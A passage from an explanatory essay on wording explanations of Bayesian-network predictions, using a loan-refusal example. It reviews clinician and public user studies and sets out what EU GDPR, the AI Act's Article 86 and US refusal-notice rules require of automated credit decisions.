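Each explanation begins with the observed facts and then describes one step at a time. The template uses "causes" for a step along an arrow and "is evidence that" for a step against it. Explaining away also has a contrastive version. If a patient has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis, the explanation begins with the fact that a patient with tuberculosis or lung cancer usually has lung cancer, and then adds that the absence of tuberculosis makes lung cancer more certain.

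The choice of verb depends heavily on the graph. The reversed loan network described earlier, in which overdraft use affects income, has exactly the same probabilities as the original. From the original, the program would write that high overdraft use "is evidence that" the applicant's income was disrupted, but from the reversed network it would write that high overdraft use "causes" the disruption. An applicant could reasonably take the second wording as a warning about overdrafts, though nothing in the lender's data supports it over the first.

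The words for strength are also imprecise. "Strongly" covers any change in the log odds between 1 and 10, so with natural logarithms it could mean that the odds were multiplied by about 3 or by about 20,000. It also describes the change in probability rather than the final probability, so missed payments would make a mix-up "strongly more likely" even though it remains improbable. A sentence about strength should therefore include the final probability.

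### Explanations in layers

Readers differ in how much detail they want, and Kyrimi and colleagues divide their explanation into three levels so that readers can stop early. The first level lists the most important findings and separates those that support the prediction from those that conflict with it. The second covers the unobserved variables next to the target that transmit the effect of the evidence to it, and the third describes how each finding affects those variables.

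If the refusal is the only evidence in the loan example and the target is a disrupted income, the first level of the explanation would be that the refusal supports a disrupted income. The second would add that the probability of missed payments has risen from 13.5 to 58.3 percent and that of high overdraft use from 25 to 53.7 percent. The third would be that the refusal supports both of these. Once the applicant has the whole file, no intermediate variables remain unknown, so the explanation ends at the first level.

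The program chooses findings for the first level by lowering its threshold until at least half of the findings qualify. This keeps the list short, and a busy doctor doesn't have to set the threshold, but the list may include trivial findings when only one or two matter.

Their sample output concerns coagulopathy, a disorder that prevents blood from clotting properly. It gives the patient an 11 percent likelihood of the disorder and reports a "14% increase" in risk over the average patient. The increase is relative, so the average patient's risk is a little under 10 percent, but a hurried reader could easily think the risk had risen by 14 percentage points. Giving both probabilities would avoid the confusion.

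### What the user studies measured

Kyrimi and colleagues tested their explanations on 16 clinicians, each of whom assessed the same 10 trauma cases. The clinicians then saw the model's prediction for every case, with an explanation for half of them. The explanations did not significantly change how much the clinicians trusted the predictions (p = 0.82), and nobody changed what they planned to do next. For patients who had the disorder, clinicians rated it as more likely when they saw an explanation, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.048). They rated 65.2 percent of the explanations as clear, and many found the third level of the explanations too wordy.

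The study could not test whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes, because it included only cases that the model got right. An explanation that increased trust in those cases might also increase trust when the model is wrong.

Sevilla and colleagues compared factor arguments with the layered method and with a plain statement of how the probability had changed. They recruited 25 people from their professional network. All had technical backgrounds, but most knew little about Bayesian networks. After dropping four who had misunderstood or rushed the task, they had the remaining 21 each rate explanations of two queries about lung disease on a scale from 1 to 5.

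| Explanation | Easy to follow | Helped me understand | Votes for the most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement of the change | 3.63 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Layered explanation | 2.93 | 3.15 | 5 |
| Factor arguments | 3.83 | 4.10 | 27 |

Factor arguments did clearly better on understanding, but their small lead over the plain statement in ease of reading could be due to chance. More than half of the answers about combining methods favoured pairing factor arguments with the plain statement. This seems sensible because the statement gives the result and the arguments explain how it was reached.

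In the largest of these studies, *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín recruited 124 people online, most of whom knew little about Bayesian networks, and gave them an introduction and a five-question quiz. Only 65.3 percent could pick out an example of a node, while about 85 percent knew that evidence can change probabilities against the direction of an arrow. The researchers then removed poor-quality responses, people who finished in under 15 minutes and those with fewer than four correct answers, which left 88 people for the analysis. The results therefore describe people who had already grasped the basics, rather than the public as a whole.

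Each participant saw one car insurance case. In one of the cases, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment had cost about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 percent. Participants first rated the prediction without an explanation, then read two factor arguments and rated those. Most agreed that the explanation helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust in it.

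This is weaker evidence than it may seem. No control group read a different text, so any plausible explanation might have received similar ratings. Participants also answered different questions before and after the explanation, so the study can't measure how much their understanding or trust changed. People can feel they understand a prediction while misunderstanding it. Babakov and colleagues acknowledge that the answers might differ if people had to rely on the predictions in a real decision.

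The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Participants asked where the initial probabilities came from and how much each fact had contributed. Several noticed that the text described a "weak" effect while the picture showed a large change. Both could be right and still confuse people, because the text described the effect along a single path and the picture showed the result of all the evidence.

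A stricter study would ask questions with correct answers. Refused applicants could read an explanation and then say whether the system would have treated an identical file differently if the applicant had never lost any income. Anyone who answered "yes" would have confused an explanation of the file with an explanation of the decision. The study could also give some participants a network with a reversed arrow or a wrong probability, to test whether the explanation helped them notice the error.

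### What the law requires

An explanation can be clear and popular with readers but still fail to meet legal duties, because those duties concern the decision itself. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, such as when the person consents or a contract makes the decision necessary, but the person can then still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

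The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her it had weighted certain data equally and gave her a score, but according to the Austrian court, that score indicated very good credit.

The CJEU held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", which had to let her understand which of her personal data the company had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judgment suggests that it could be sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator,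 which then decides how much the person may see.

The duty can fall on a credit agency as well as a lender. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 judgment, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. As of July 2026, a separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

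*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of an AI system. It applies to most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among them. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

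Article 86 has a start date of 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 without changing Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that duties the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates. However, the postponed provisions include the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk, so a lender might argue that Article 86 does not yet cover them. The amended Act also exempts most systems in use before the postponed date unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption could keep a private lender's existing software outside Article 86 for years. For now, the GDPR seems the safer basis for a refused applicant's request.

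As described in the first section, any reasons in a US refusal notice must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored.

None of these provisions mentions Bayesian networks, so the table is an interpretation. It assumes that the lender's software uses only missed payments and overdraft use.

| Answer from the network | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability: "your income was probably disrupted" (0.740) | No | No | No |
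| MAP state: "a disrupted income and no mix-up" | No | No | No |
| Sufficient reason: "your missed payments were enough for a refusal" | In part | In part | Yes, if it omits none of the actual reasons |
| Causal statement: "without the missed payments, the risk of refusal would be 20 percent, not 95" | Probably, if it also names the other data used | Probably, if it also describes the system's role | Yes, if it omits none of the actual reasons |

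The first two answers fail because the software never received the applicant's income. Even a correct posterior for the decision, such as a 95 percent probability of refusal, gives the outcome without a reason. If the lender had used the network to infer a disrupted income and then counted it against the applicant, the lender would have to disclose the inferred income as a factor in the decision.

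A sufficient reason may leave out other data the system used. In the loan example, no sufficient reason exists, because the software doesn't always give the same answer to the same file. The causal statement comes closest to what the CJEU suggested, if it describes a change to the file and not to the applicant's circumstances. If the figures come from a surrogate, the lender must first check them against the software, because the law concerns the procedure the lender actually used.

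For the applicant with both marks on file, the lender could write:

"Our software refused your application automatically. It used two facts from your credit file: missed payments and high overdraft use. It refuses 95 percent of applications with both, 60 percent with missed payments only, 20 percent with high overdraft use only and 5 percent with neither. If the missed payments are not yours, you can ask us to correct the file and review the decision."

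All four percentages come from the table for refusal, so an auditor can check them by running the software. The final sentence matters because about 15 percent of files like this one are mixed up with somebody else's, and the applicant may be the only person who can spot the mistake.
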